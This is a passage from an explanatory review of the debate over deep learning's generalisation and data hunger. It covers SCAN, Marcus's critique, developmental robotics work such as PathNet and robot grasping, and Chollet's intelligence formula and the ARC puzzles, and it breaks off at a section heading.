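The failures were also partial. With 8 longer "jump" commands added to the training data, the best network got 38.3% of the rest right, and with 32 it got 88.4%. The network could learn the pattern, but it needed examples for each new verb, while a system that applied a rule would need none. Lake and Baroni suggested that this was one reason networks need so much data. In the test on long commands, the network failed partly because it stopped too early. When the researchers forced the output to the right length, the best score rose from 20.8% to 60.2%.

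The network can fairly be defended on the grounds that "jump" never appeared with another word in its training data, so a system that learned "jump stands alone" had learned something true about its examples. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) makes this point and reports that a network with a different design did substantially better. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct response to Lake and Baroni, disputes whether success on SCAN would be evidence of strong generalisation. Lake and Baroni also did not test people on SCAN; they wrote only that they suspected people would manage.

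### Marcus and the odd numbers

Marcus, then a professor of psychology at New York University, published *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* in January 2018. Two of its ten concerns bear directly on the dispute: that deep learning is "data hungry", and that it is shallow and transfers poorly to changed conditions. Two others, that engineers rarely give networks prior knowledge and that networks depend on a stable world, support them.

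On data, Marcus gave the example of an invented word, "schmister", defined as a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. From that one sentence, a reader can work out whether she has any schmisters. Marcus said that deep learning had no mechanism for learning from a definition like this. That claim is now out of date, since today's language models do it routinely.

His evidence on transfer came from other teams. One found that a network trained on the Atari game Breakout failed after slight changes to the game, such as moving the paddle to a different height. Another added a misleading sentence to the passages in a reading test, and the average accuracy of sixteen models dropped from 75% to 36%.

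Marcus traced most of these problems to one cause, which he had demonstrated in 1997 by training small networks to output the number they were given. He wrote the numbers in binary, with one input unit and one output unit for each digit, and used only even numbers for training. The networks copied some new even numbers correctly but failed on every odd number. Given 15, for instance, they returned 14.

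This happens because of how gradient descent works. Even numbers end in 0 in binary (14 is 1110, while 15 is 1111), so the last input unit was off throughout training. The gradient for a weight is proportional to the activity of the unit that feeds it, so the weights leading from that unit never changed from their random starting values. The last output unit had to be off in every example, so it learned to stay off. Adding units or layers did not help. Using the same weights for every digit would help, because whatever the network learned about the other digits would then apply to the last one too. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, share weights in this way across the parts of a picture, and Marcus accepted that they solve this one class of problem.

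The experiment is clean, but as with the parabola, the training examples do not determine which answer is right. "Round down to the nearest even number" fits them as well as "copy the number" does.

Marcus cited Chollet more for support than for arguments. He counted Chollet among the leading figures who had begun to imply that deep learning was approaching a wall, and noted that the closing chapters of Chollet's textbook make "quite similar points" about inputs outside the training data. Marcus's own version of that idea dates from 1998 and doesn't use Chollet's geometry. Their remedies were also similar, since Marcus wanted to combine neural networks with the older kind of AI that manipulates symbols by explicit rules. Marcus thanked Chollet for comments on his draft, and Lake and Baroni thanked Marcus. The critics' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked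 separately, though the experiments don't depend on it.

### Learn it or build it in?

The most direct reply to Lake and colleagues came from DeepMind, which had built the DQN. Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues (2017), including the company's co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, published a commentary called *Building machines that learn and think for themselves*. They agreed with Lake and colleagues that human-like intelligence needs rich internal models and prior knowledge, but disagreed about where engineers should get them.

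Botvinick and colleagues argued that building knowledge in by hand only works where somebody already has a good theory. Physics has one, and handwriting more or less does, but nobody could write down a comparable model of human dialogue, Japanese cuisine or ice skating. Lake and colleagues had objected that a rival network needed extensive practice before it could produce new characters from one example. Botvinick and colleagues answered that Bayesian Program Learning also relied on extensive experience, which came from the people who designed it.

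They accepted some built-in assumptions but favoured general ones, such as convolution's assumption that an object is the same object wherever it appears in the picture. They also pointed to networks that learn how to learn. Such a network trains slowly on a great many small tasks until it can pick up a new one from a few examples, in some cases by storing the examples in a memory without changing any weights. On this view, prior knowledge comes from the slow training and nobody has to write it down.

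Psychologists made a similar case. In *Building on prior knowledge without building it in* (2017), Hansen, Lampinen and colleagues argued that committing to compositional representations has many drawbacks, and that networks could learn to learn efficiently without them. Their co-author James McClelland had led the revival of neural networks in psychology in the 1980s. In *Back to the future* (2017), Çağlar and Hanson went further, arguing that networks already build models implicitly. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, a developmental roboticist, wrote another of the commentaries.

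Since Lake and colleagues had taken no position on whether the ingredients are innate or learned, much of the disagreement was about research strategy. Botvinick and colleagues thought the two sides might be converging. The main question was whether general-purpose training could produce the ingredients from a practical amount of data. In 2017, the best evidence on either side came from handwritten characters and old video games.

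### The Atari gap since then

Botvinick and colleagues also said that the DQN's need for data was already shrinking, and they were right about the direction. Researchers now measure this with a benchmark called Atari 100K. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) describes it as giving a system 100,000 moves in each of 26 games, with each move lasting four frames. That is 400,000 frames per game, or about two hours of play, which is one five-hundredth of what the DQN had and about what the professional had.

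In 2021, EfficientZero, which learns a model of each game and plans with it, exceeded the human reference scores on average within this budget. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) compares several later systems that also learn a model of the game, including DreamerV3 and IRIS, with others that do not. The successful models are learned, with no hand-written physics or psychology, which favours DeepMind's side of the argument about method. Their success also fits Lake and colleagues' view that a model of the game is worth having.

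An average across games can mislead, though. On the benchmark, 0% is random play and 100% is the human score. A system that scored 15% on two games and 300% on a third would average 110%, above human level, despite playing far worse than humans on two of the three games.

On some individual games, the new system still scores far below humans. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (November 2026), it scores 1,204.5 on Alien after two hours of play, against 7,128 for the human and 184.8 for random moves. That is about 15% of the way from random play to the human score. On Amidar, a maze game, it gets about 16% of the way. Results also vary by method. In *NASDAQ* (2026), DreamerV3 scores 20,300 on BattleZone and the paper's own system scores 4,880, while their scores on Alien are almost the same.

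All of these figures measure game scores. A system could score 100% on every game and still be unable to do what Lake and colleagues asked of a Frostbite player, which was to switch without retraining to a new goal, such as catching fish or beating a friend by only a little.

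## 2016 to 2019: the argument in developmental robotics

Researchers in developmental robotics had a practical reason to worry about how much data deep learning needs, besides the theoretical ones that Chollet and the cognitive scientists gave. A video game runs as fast as the computer allows, so DeepMind could give its Atari network 924 hours of play on each game without wearing anything out. A robot can practise only as fast as its motors move, and it breaks. The researchers also wanted a machine that would keep learning for years in environments that engineers had not prepared, which image classifiers are not expected to do.

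### Six charges

Camilleri and Prescott (2017), of the University of Sheffield's psychology department, made the most direct attack on deep learning in developmental robotics. Their nine-page paper, *Analysing the Limitations of Deep Learning for Developmental Robotics*, lists six disadvantages for robots that have to work in homes, conference venues and streets. It contains no experiments, so its value depends on its arguments and the work it cites.

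Camilleri and Prescott's first objection is that deep networks are opaque. In a symbolic model, such as a graph of probabilities, each node stands for a whole thing, for instance a spoken word. An engineer can trace the active nodes to find out why the model responded as it did, but somebody has to define the nodes by hand. A deep network learns its own features and spreads the word over many units that mean little individually. Nobody can prove that such a network will behave correctly, so engineers can only test it on examples, which include abnormal conditions only if someone thought of them. An untested case can be dangerous in a robot, which may fall on whoever is below if it takes the top stair for level floor, whereas a classifier that misreads a photograph of a staircase only produces a wrong label. Camilleri and Prescott wanted an algorithm that finds patterns automatically and still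 stores them in a form people can read, but they did not say how to build one. The older readable systems were no substitute, because deep networks had already overtaken hand-written programs at recognising images.

The second charge is that deep learning needs large amounts of data, usually labelled. The data a home robot needs most comes from one particular home, and no family will label thousands of pictures of its kitchen. Camilleri and Prescott add that a system that learns from statistics cannot remember a one-off event, such as buying your first car. A household robot would often need to remember such events, for example when someone tells it once that a cupboard is off limits. They proposed a network that adds units as new experiences arrive, then compresses them into a simpler network once it has enough observations to generalise. This would give the robot a fast memory for single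 events and a slower store of general knowledge. The design is reasonable, but the claim that deep learning could not do anything similar was too strong. The DeepMind researchers who replied to Lake and colleagues had already pointed to networks with an attached memory that store new examples without changing any weights.

Camilleri and Prescott's examples of narrowness are AlphaGo, which could not learn chess and still play Go, and WaveNet, DeepMind's speech generator, which could not learn animal sounds and still produce human ones. A robot in a home has to do both the laundry and the dishes, and to connect what a plate looks like with how heavy it feels. They say that narrow systems cannot combine separate senses in this way, and offer no specific remedy for this problem. An earlier experiment, described in Sigaud and Droniou's *Towards Deep Developmental Learning* (2016), contradicts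 them. A deep network received pictures of handwritten digits, recordings of their spoken names, and the joint positions of iCub, a humanoid robot, as its arm drew them. Combining the three made the network's classification considerably more robust. The demonstration was small, since its designers had fixed the number of classes in advance and used tidy, standardised images.

Another criticism is that networks cannot detect when an input is unfamiliar. A classifier usually ends with a softmax, a formula that turns the scores for the known classes into percentages that add up to 100, with no option for "none of these". Suppose a kitchen robot knows only cups, plates and bowls, and it sees a kitten that scores 5, 1 and 0 for those classes. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so "cup" gets 148.4 / (148.4 + 2.7 + 1), or 97.6%. In a photo album this error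 produces a wrong caption, but a robot may try to pick up the kitten as if it were a cup. Camilleri and Prescott wanted a fully probabilistic model that recognises unfamiliar things and asks a person what they are.

Many roboticists agreed. *The Limits and Potentials of Deep Learning for Robotics* (Sünderhauf, Brock and colleagues, 2018) set out six levels of learning ability for robot vision and put the best object detectors of the time at level zero, because these were built on the assumption that every object they met would belong to a class from training. The paper also named partial remedies that did not require abandoning neural networks, such as training several networks and using their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty.

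Camilleri and Prescott's weakest criticism concerns generative models. A generative model can both recognise a cup and produce an image of a typical one. They thought robots needed this ability to look for a particular object, as people do when the features of a lost item seem to stand out from the clutter, and to show a person something unfamiliar and ask for its name. They were right that generative adversarial networks, the best generative networks of the time, were unstable to train. But they wrongly described the method as one network that classifies an image and another that rebuilds an image from the class. One network makes images from random numbers, the other tries to tell them from real ones, and the two train against each other. Image generators have since largely moved to diffusion models, which do not require training two networks against each other.

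### Learning a new skill and keeping the old one

The remaining charge, about transfer, has the most consequences and the most mistakes. Camilleri and Prescott define transfer learning as applying knowledge from one task to a similar new one, and say that deep learning cannot do it by itself. Their evidence is that a network trained on one task and then on a similar one learns the second much faster but forgets the first. By their own definition, the faster learning is transfer, and the network's failure is in retaining the first skill.

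Researchers call this failure catastrophic forgetting. A network with two weights can show it. Suppose its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and both weights start at zero. In task A, the input is (1, 1) and the right answer is 2. Both weights get the same gradient, so training raises each to 1. In task B, the input is (1, 0) and the right answer is 3. The second weight does not affect this output, so its gradient is zero and training changes only the first weight, from 1 to 3. The network now gets B right, but for A it returns 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2.

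Weights of 3 and −1 would have solved both tasks, and gradient descent would have found them if the examples of A and B had been mixed together. Training on B alone erased the network's ability to do A because the loss for B doesn't measure performance on A. Developers of image classifiers avoid this problem by shuffling their training data, so that cats and dogs arrive in random order. A robot's experience comes in the order things happen, perhaps a month of laundry followed by a week of cooking.

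An engineer who only wants to keep the old skill can save a copy of the old network. The robot then needs a way to choose which copy to load, and nothing it learns about plates will improve its handling of cups. A home robot needs to retain old skills and transfer learning between tasks, and ordinary retraining often achieves only the transfer.

Camilleri and Prescott are wrong to call PathNet, a 2017 system from DeepMind, the first demonstration of transfer learning within deep learning. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues had already measured transfer layer by layer in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014). They divided the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into two random halves and trained an eight-layer network on the first half. They then copied its first few layers into a new network, gave the remaining layers random weights,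 and trained the new network on the second half. When all the layers could keep learning, the new network was on average 1.6% more accurate than one trained only on the second half. Extra training time did not explain the gain, because networks trained for equally long on the second half alone did not show it.

Yosinski and colleagues did not claim to be first either, and mentioned successful transfers from 2013. One is a system by Girshick and others for finding objects in pictures. Camilleri and Prescott also cite it, as a success in separating objects from their background.

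PathNet's contribution was to combine transfer with retention. Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2017), in *PathNet*, divided each layer of a large network into modules, which are small networks themselves. A path is a choice of up to three or four modules per layer. For each task the system works as follows:

1. It creates 64 random paths and trains each of them briefly.
2. It compares their results, and replaces losing paths with slightly altered copies of winning ones. This is a genetic algorithm, the kind of method Chollet suggested for searching through programs.
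3. When the task is learned, it freezes the weights on the best path and resets all the others to random values.
4. It creates new paths for the next task. They can run through the frozen modules but cannot change them.

PathNet keeps the old skill because later training cannot change the weights that skill depends on. On Atari games, it learned a second game 1.33 times as fast as a network starting from scratch, compared with 1.16 times for ordinary fine-tuning, in which training continues on the new task. Earlier training can also slow learning. On a task of telling two noisy handwritten digits apart, a network starting from scratch needed 195 rounds of training, PathNet needed 167, and the fine-tuned network needed 229.

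Freezing also leaves PathNet fewer modules to train on later tasks. The digit version had ten modules in each layer and used up to three per layer on each path, so three unrelated tasks could leave only one module free per layer. Fernando and colleagues present PathNet as a first step and compare it to the earlier progressive neural networks, which add a new frozen column for each task.

Camilleri and Prescott objected to the trial and error in PathNet's genetic algorithm. They blamed forgetting on backpropagation, the procedure that calculates the gradient layer by layer, because it changes what every unit stands for. They proposed giving each unit a fixed meaning and adding new units when a new problem needs them. Two robots could then match up their units and merge what they had learned.

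The ImageNet experiment suggests that fixing units can reduce accuracy. Yosinski and colleagues also tried freezing the copied layers. The first two layers, which detect simple features such as edges and patches of colour, worked almost perfectly on the new classes, but accuracy fell as they froze more. It fell even when the copied layers came from a network trained on the same classes, because neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during training and new layers on top of frozen ones could not recover the fit. Camilleri and Prescott do not discuss this problem or explain how to match units that two robots have grown separately in different homes.

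### Robots that choose their own goals

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, of the French research institute Inria, objected more to the way people train neural networks than to the networks themselves. An engineer specifies a new loss or score for every task, and the network learns the task from a large database prepared in advance. Children choose what to practise. They learn in stages, with each skill making the next one possible, and they learn in a body, with limited time, energy and computing power. The body's physical form can also reduce the computation needed to move. Mechanical legs with human proportions can walk down a gentle slope without any computation.

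Oudeyer and his colleagues had been building robots on this principle for more than a decade. They began with intrinsic motivation, which psychologists define as doing something for its own sake, without an outside reward. To give a robot something similar, they needed a measure of how interesting an activity is. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, used learning progress, in a mechanism called Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity that makes a robot favour situations in which its predictions are improving fastest. Novelty and the size of the robot's prediction errors are poor measures, because a robot that seeks out whatever it predicts worst could watch television static indefinitely. With learning progress, static scores zero because predictions about it never improve, and so does a blank wall, because there is nothing left to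 learn. *The Playground Experiment*, by Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues, tested the mechanism on a real robot, whose activities became more complex over time although nobody had programmed the sequence.

Curiosity about movements has a drawback. A robot may learn ten ways of pushing a ball forward when it would be more useful to push the ball in ten directions. Baranes and Oudeyer (2013), in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots*, therefore made the robot choose among goals, and let it find the movements afterwards. Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer (2017), in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, explain the method with a wheeled robot and a ball:

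1. The robot picks a goal, such as moving the ball one metre to the right.
2. It searches its memory for the movement that should come closest to this, and varies it a little.
3. It carries out the movement and records where the ball went.
4. It scores the result with R = exp(−‖g − d‖²), where g is the displacement it wanted and d is the one it got. A perfect result scores 1.
5. It notes whether its scores on goals of this kind are improving, and more often picks goals where they are.

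If the ball goes one metre to the left by mistake, the error is two metres and the score is e⁻⁴, or about 0.02. But the robot has stored the attempt. If its goal is later to move the ball one metre to the left and half a metre forward, the same movement scores e^−0.25, or 0.78, so a failure at one goal is a good starting point for another. The robot will also pick impossible goals, such as moving the ball a hundred metres in a room ten metres wide. Its scores on those never improve, so it gradually picks them less often.

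Forestier and colleagues tried this on a real humanoid robot with several objects around it, some of which it could use as tools to move others. Its goals covered several hundred dimensions, and nobody gave it a final target. It progressed from simple skills to more complex ones, including nested tool use, in which it used one object to control another that acted on a third. They compared it with a robot that practised only the complex skills, one that made random movements, and one that followed a handwritten curriculum. Practising a variety of goals could teach the complex skills more efficiently than practising only those skills. The whole system learned on board as the robot practised, using a Raspberry Pi 3, a computer the size of a bank card.

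This is good evidence that the choice of practice matters, but it does not show that the method would work in a home. The engineers supplied the space of possible goals, so they had already decided which features of the world were worth changing. *Unsupervised Learning of Goal Spaces for Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration* (2018) addressed this by having the system learn its representation of goals by observing another agent. The robot also learned by storing and searching past attempts, without a deep network, so the experiment does not show how much a deep network would gain from choosing its own goals. Oudeyer saw this as an opportunity, since in 2017 a few researchers had added curiosity to deep reinforcement learning but hardly anyone had let such systems choose their own goals.

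### Joining deep learning to robotics

Sigaud and Droniou argued for such a combination a year before Camilleri and Prescott's paper. They start with the example of a person who knows how heavy a mug feels, several ways to pick it up, whether it would break, and that it can keep a sheet of paper from blowing away. Developmental roboticists wanted robots to acquire such knowledge by handling things, but in practice engineers supplied part of it by choosing features such as size, shape and speed of movement, and the robot learned only how its actions changed those features.

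Deep networks can extract features from raw camera images, sounds and joint positions. Sigaud and Droniou expected this to work because a robot's sensory data follow regular patterns and so lie near manifolds, which deep networks are good at finding. Chollet soon described the same ability as the limit of deep learning, but it was a large step forward for robots that still depended on hand-written features.

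Some developmental roboticists thought deep learning had two shortcomings. Most of it relied on labels, and nobody can label everything an autonomous robot senses, so they preferred to train networks to reconstruct their own input or predict what comes next. Most networks also dealt with static patterns, whereas a robot has to understand events that take time. When a robot pushes an object, the object may roll away, slide along with the robot's finger, topple over or stay put, and the robot has to watch for a while to find out which.

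Training was also too slow to run on the robot as it worked. Sigaud and Droniou suggested that the robot could gather experience by day and retrain on it at night, as animals seem to replay experience during sleep. Mixing in older experience also helps prevent catastrophic forgetting, as the example with two weights shows. Sigaud and Droniou noted that curiosity and deep learning could help each other, since measuring learning progress requires some way of sorting experience into regions, but they knew of no attempt to combine the two.

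Roboticists had become more receptive to deep learning by the time Sünderhauf and colleagues published their paper, which grew out of a 2016 workshop called "Are the Skeptics Right?" where hardly any sceptics remained. They compared deep networks with the physics-based models that roboticists traditionally use. The laws of physics apply everywhere, so these models need little data and work in new situations, but they fail easily when the robot's estimates of mass, friction or position are slightly off. Deep networks tolerate such errors well, but only in situations similar to those they were trained on.

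The roboticists therefore wanted to program the parts of a problem they understood and let a neural network learn the rest. A network trained on unlimited data to track a flying drone would presumably end up learning the Bayes filter, the standard algorithm for estimating a position from noisy measurements. It makes more sense to program the filter and have a network learn what nobody can write down, such as how the drone's sensors behave, as one of their references had done. This is close to Chollet's proposal of programs that contain neural networks, although the roboticists mostly meant to write the program themselves.

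### What the data cost

Sünderhauf and colleagues give a simple example of how much training a network can need. A network had to learn to move a robot arm from a random position to a random target, using only camera images. It needed about 50 million steps, which took 24 hours on a cluster of computers running a simulator. They calculated that the same training would have taken 53 days of continuous practice on the real arm, not counting the extra runs needed to choose good settings.

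In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning*, Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016) at Google had between 6 and 14 robot arms pick things out of metal bins for two months, making more than 800,000 attempts. The arms checked their own success, for example by testing whether the gripper had closed completely, so nobody had to label the data. The team used the attempts to train a network to estimate, from a camera image and a proposed movement, the chance that the movement would end in a successful grasp. The arm could then compare many possible movements several times a second and choose the one most likely to succeed.

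The researchers tested the system on objects not used in training. The table gives the failure rate over the first 30 attempts as the arms emptied a bin.

| System | Training images | Failed grasps |
|---|---|---|
| Random movements | none | 72.5% |
| Hand-designed system with a depth camera | none | 50.8% |
| Network, first eighth of the data | 182,249 | 47.5% |
| Network, first quarter | 407,729 | 36.7% |
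| Network, first half | 900,162 | 25.0% |
| Network, all the data | 2,898,410 | 17.5% |

More data clearly helped, but the final system still failed about one time in six. The effect of quantity is hard to isolate, because the later attempts were longer and more successful, so the later data was also better. The system could grasp new objects, which counts against the strictest reading of local generalisation, in which even slight differences from the training data cause failure. However, Levine and colleagues did not expect it to work with very different robots, or on shelves or in narrow compartments, because all the training took place on flat surfaces. The project also bears on Camilleri and Prescott's idea of merging robots' knowledge, because one network trained on data from all the arms, so they shared what they learned without any matching of units.

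OpenAI chose simulation and used far more of it. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a network to turn a cube with one five-fingered hand. A standard program worked out which moves would solve the puzzle, so the network only had to carry them out. The network accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated practice over several months, on 64 graphics processors and 920 computers with 32 processor cores each. This total overstates what a single training run would need, because the team kept changing the simulator and the network.

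Simulators are never quite accurate, and a network trained in one can depend on its inaccuracies. The team trained a separate network to judge the cube's position from camera images. When every simulated scene used the same settings, its estimate of the cube's orientation was off by about 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees on real images. When the lighting, colours and camera angles varied at random, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees. For the hand, the team automated this variation with a program that started with one simulated world. It widened the ranges of friction, gravity and other properties whenever the network coped with the current ones, so that real conditions fell within the training range.

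Each version of the network had ten trials on the real hand. A full scramble required 43 successful steps, each either a quarter-turn of a face or a flip of the whole cube. Using a cube with built-in sensors that reported the angles of its faces, the best network completed half of the sequence in six trials and all of it in two. With cameras alone, the counts were two and zero. A network trained for two weeks with ranges of variation set by hand never got halfway.

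The hand also kept turning the cube when the researchers put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together or prodded the cube with a toy giraffe, none of which the training had included. They did not measure how much worse it did under these conditions. The hand appeared more likely to drop the cube early in a trial, and Akkaya and colleagues suspect this was because the network's short-term memory had not yet gathered enough information about how the cube behaved. If so, the network was adapting to the cube during the trial without changing its weights.

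## 2019 to 2021: a definition of intelligence, a test, and a quarrel over interpolation

OpenAI's robot hand had about 13,000 years of simulated practice, which nobody could tell from how often it finished turning the cube. Chollet thought researchers throughout AI compared systems by their skill and ignored what it took to acquire that skill. In November 2019, a few weeks after OpenAI published its results, *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) proposed a different quantity to measure and a set of puzzles for measuring it.

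### Buying skill

A system's skill at a task can come from knowledge its engineers built in, from practice, or from its own ability to generalise, and a test score does not separate these. Noughts and crosses has fewer than 6,000 positions, so a programmer can store the best move for each in a table. The table plays perfectly, but it has learned nothing and is useless on a four-by-four board. With enough examples, a program can also do well at almost any fixed task by copying the answer to the nearest stored one. Chollet says that engineers can "buy" skill in either way, and that this hides how well the system generalises.

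One of his examples is OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at champion level in 2019. It had trained on about 45,000 years of play and could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, non-champion players found strategies that reliably beat it.

Chollet thinks people came to measure intelligence by skill because the method works for humans. Someone who plays chess well learned it within one lifetime, from a starting point much like everyone else's, so the skill is some evidence of general ability. A chess program is not limited in either way. By the second edition of his textbook (Manning), he called the general problem the "shortcut rule", in a section of the closing chapter, *Conclusions*. The rule is that engineers who optimise one measure of success tend to achieve it at the expense of everything the measure leaves out.

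The 2019 paper also adds a category, broad generalisation, between local and extreme generalisation. It is the ability to handle unforeseen situations within one wide domain, like that of a robot that could make coffee in any kitchen. A situation counts as unforeseen only if the system's developers did not foresee it either, because otherwise they could have prepared the system for it.

### The formula

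Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. In slightly simplified notation, the formula is

I = Avg over T of [ ω · θ · Σ over C of Pr(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

The symbols mean the following:

- T is a task, and the average covers every task in the chosen range.
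- θ is the level of skill that counts as sufficient on the task, and ω is a weight that makes skill on different tasks comparable.
- C is a curriculum, the sequence of situations and feedback that the system meets in training. Pr(C) is its probability, and the sum covers the curricula that bring the system up to θ.
- GD is the generalisation difficulty, P the priors and E the experience.

The last three rely on algorithmic complexity, written H. The complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line loop prints them, while a million random digits need a program about as long as themselves. H(a | b) is the length of the shortest program that produces a from input b.

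Let S be the shortest program that reaches skill θ on the task, and let S′ be the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations. Then:

- GD = H(S | S′) / H(S). This is the share of the solution that the best training-time program does not supply.
- P = [H(S) − H(S | system at the start)] / H(S). This is the share of the solution that the system already contains before training.
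- E adds up, over all training steps, the relevant information in the new data that the system does not yet have, and divides the total by H(S). Irrelevant data and repeats of what the system already knows add nothing.

Suppose a task has a solution 1,000 bits long, and the training examples determine 600 of those bits, so GD is 0.4. Two systems each start with 200 useful bits built in, so P is 0.2. Each example offers 40 bits that the system lacks. The quick learner absorbs all 40 and reaches the required skill after 10 examples, so E = 400/1,000 = 0.4. The slow learner absorbs a tenth of what each example offers, so the information it missed counts as new when it appears again. It needs 100 examples, so E = 4,000/1,000 = 4. With the weights set to 1, the scores are as follows.

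| System | P | E | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner, 10 examples | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| Slow learner, 100 examples | 0.2 | 4 | 0.10 |
| Hand-written solution, no examples | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |

An ordinary benchmark would rank all three equal. The formula puts the quick learner about seven times ahead of the slow one. (This holds GD fixed. A longer curriculum would probably determine more of the solution, which would lower GD and the slow learner's score with it.)

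The last row is awkward for Chollet. He writes that a system that can do the task from the start should score poorly, because the task has hardly any generalisation difficulty (GD) once we account for what the developer knew. But GD as he defines it depends only on the task and the curriculum, so the hand-written program scores higher than a system that learned something.

The definition also gives an odd result for the earlier parabola. The shortest program that fits the points between −2 and 2 is x·x, which is also correct at 10. GD is therefore about zero, and no system can earn credit for solving this task, even though the ReLU network fails it. This happens because the definition favours short programs, so a task with almost no GD can still be hard for a learner with a different preference.

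### Coloured grids

Nobody can calculate the formula for a real system, so Chollet designed a test that controls its variables. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now known as ARC-AGI-1) contains 1,000 hand-made tasks: 400 for training, 400 for public evaluation and 200 kept hidden. Each task shows an average of about three pairs of coloured grids, and each pair consists of an input and the output that an unstated rule produces from it. The solver must then produce the output for a new input and choose its size. Grids can be up to 30 by 30, with ten possible colours per cell. The solver gets three tries, and an answer counts only if every cell is right.

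The few demonstrations limit experience. The hidden tasks are meant to be new to the developers as well as to their systems. To limit prior knowledge, Chollet restricted the tasks to what the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and others call core knowledge, a small set of expectations that people are thought to have from birth or soon after. The ARC tasks draw on the expectations that objects persist and affect each other by contact, that some objects pursue goals, and that things can be counted and their numbers compared. They also draw on elementary geometry, such as symmetry, rotation and containment. No task requires language. ARC Prize, the organisation that now runs the tests, explains that a puzzle in English would favour systems trained on a great deal of text and handicap people who don't speak English.

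In one puzzle of the kind Chollet uses, every input is a black grid with small coloured shapes scattered over it, and every output is a three-by-three grid containing one shape.

| Demonstration | Shapes in the input | Output | Rules that still fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | three blue crosses, one red diagonal line | blue cross | keep the blue shape; keep the cross; keep the largest; keep the commonest |
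| 2 | four red U-shapes, two blue crosses | red U | keep the largest; keep the commonest |
| 3 | five green diagonal lines, two blue U-shapes | green line | keep the commonest |

The test input contains six yellow T-shapes, four red U-shapes and a green diagonal line. The answer is a yellow T, with five yellow cells and four black ones. No demonstration contained a T or anything yellow, so a solver that had only learned to associate colours or shapes with answers would fail. A person needs to see which cells belong together and to count, and both abilities are on the core knowledge list.

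### People, and the winner of 2020

Chollet's paper gives little evidence of how well people do on ARC. Each task was solved by at least one of three people with high IQs working separately, which shows only that the tasks can be solved. Psychologists later measured ordinary performance. In 2021, Johnson, Vong and colleagues gave people 40 of the tasks, and the average participant solved 84%. In a much larger study in 2024, LeGris, Vong and colleagues found averages of 76% on the training tasks and 64% on the harder public evaluation tasks. Nearly every task was solved by at least one participant within three tries.

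The first public competition ran in 2020 on Kaggle, a website for data science contests. The winner, Johan Sokrates Wind, who competed as "icecuber", solved about 20% of the hidden tasks without a neural network. He wrote 142 grid operations by hand, such as cropping, mirroring and picking out shapes of one colour. For each task, his program applied chains of up to four operations to the input grids, overlaid the partial results, and kept the combinations that reproduced the demonstrations. There are about 400 million chains of four, so he put much of his work into making the search fast and discarding duplicates.

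This is program synthesis, the remedy Chollet had proposed in 2017, but without learning to guide the search. Its success was limited, yet it beat anything that deep learning could do on the test at the time, and Chollet had built the test to make this point. The result also exposed a weakness in the test, because many of the puzzles were within reach of brute force. The organisers of later contests found that about half the hidden tasks had been solved by at least one 2020 entry. A score therefore partly reflected the programmer's choice of operations. Chollet had warned in the paper that 1,000 tasks with overlapping ideas might be open to shortcuts.

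### Whether the puzzles measure general ability

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an analysis of rival definitions of artificial general intelligence, raises the possibility that a test built so tightly around one class of abstraction puzzle may measure only aptitude for that class. Chollet conceded in 2019 that nobody had established the test's validity, meaning its power to predict performance elsewhere. He still argued that a machine that matched people on it could learn a wide range of jobs from a handful of demonstrations, and he pointed out that people's scores on similar intelligence tests predict their success in many other activities.

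Chollet's own argument about chess counts against this. Test scores predict other abilities in people because people share the same basic cognitive makeup, which a machine built to solve grid puzzles need not have. Wind's program, for example, could solve 20% of ARC's tasks but do nothing else.

A correct answer to one puzzle also does not establish a skill. Recent reasoning models solve nearly all of ARC-AGI-1, and *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether they have learned the rule behind each puzzle well enough to reuse it in closely related ways. Someone who understood the puzzle above could also draw a new input whose answer is a green cross, but the original test does not require this.

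Others object more to the definition than to the test. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts skill-acquisition efficiency as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence as a whole reduces to it. In Chollet's formula someone else always supplies the task, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that the definition does not consider whether a system sets its own goals. Oudeyer and his colleagues, whose robots chose what to practise, would have regarded that as a serious omission.

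### Whether core knowledge is innate

Chollet says the priors in ARC are as close as possible to innate human ones, but concedes that psychologists may not fully understand core knowledge and that his tasks may not capture it well. His formula doesn't require priors to be innate, because P measures whatever the system contains before training starts. What an adult learned from years of stacking blocks would count as a prior, just as genes would.

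The question does matter for comparing people with machines, though, because the two need to start level. If children learn to count and to recognise symmetry from thousands of hours of play, then an adult who solves a puzzle from three examples is using far more than three examples. A reviewer had already raised this objection with Lake and colleagues about Frostbite. Core knowledge makes the comparison fairer than an Atari game would, because the list of assumptions is short and public and developers can build them in, but nobody has measured how much core knowledge a given person or program has.

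### Whether anyone can compute the formula

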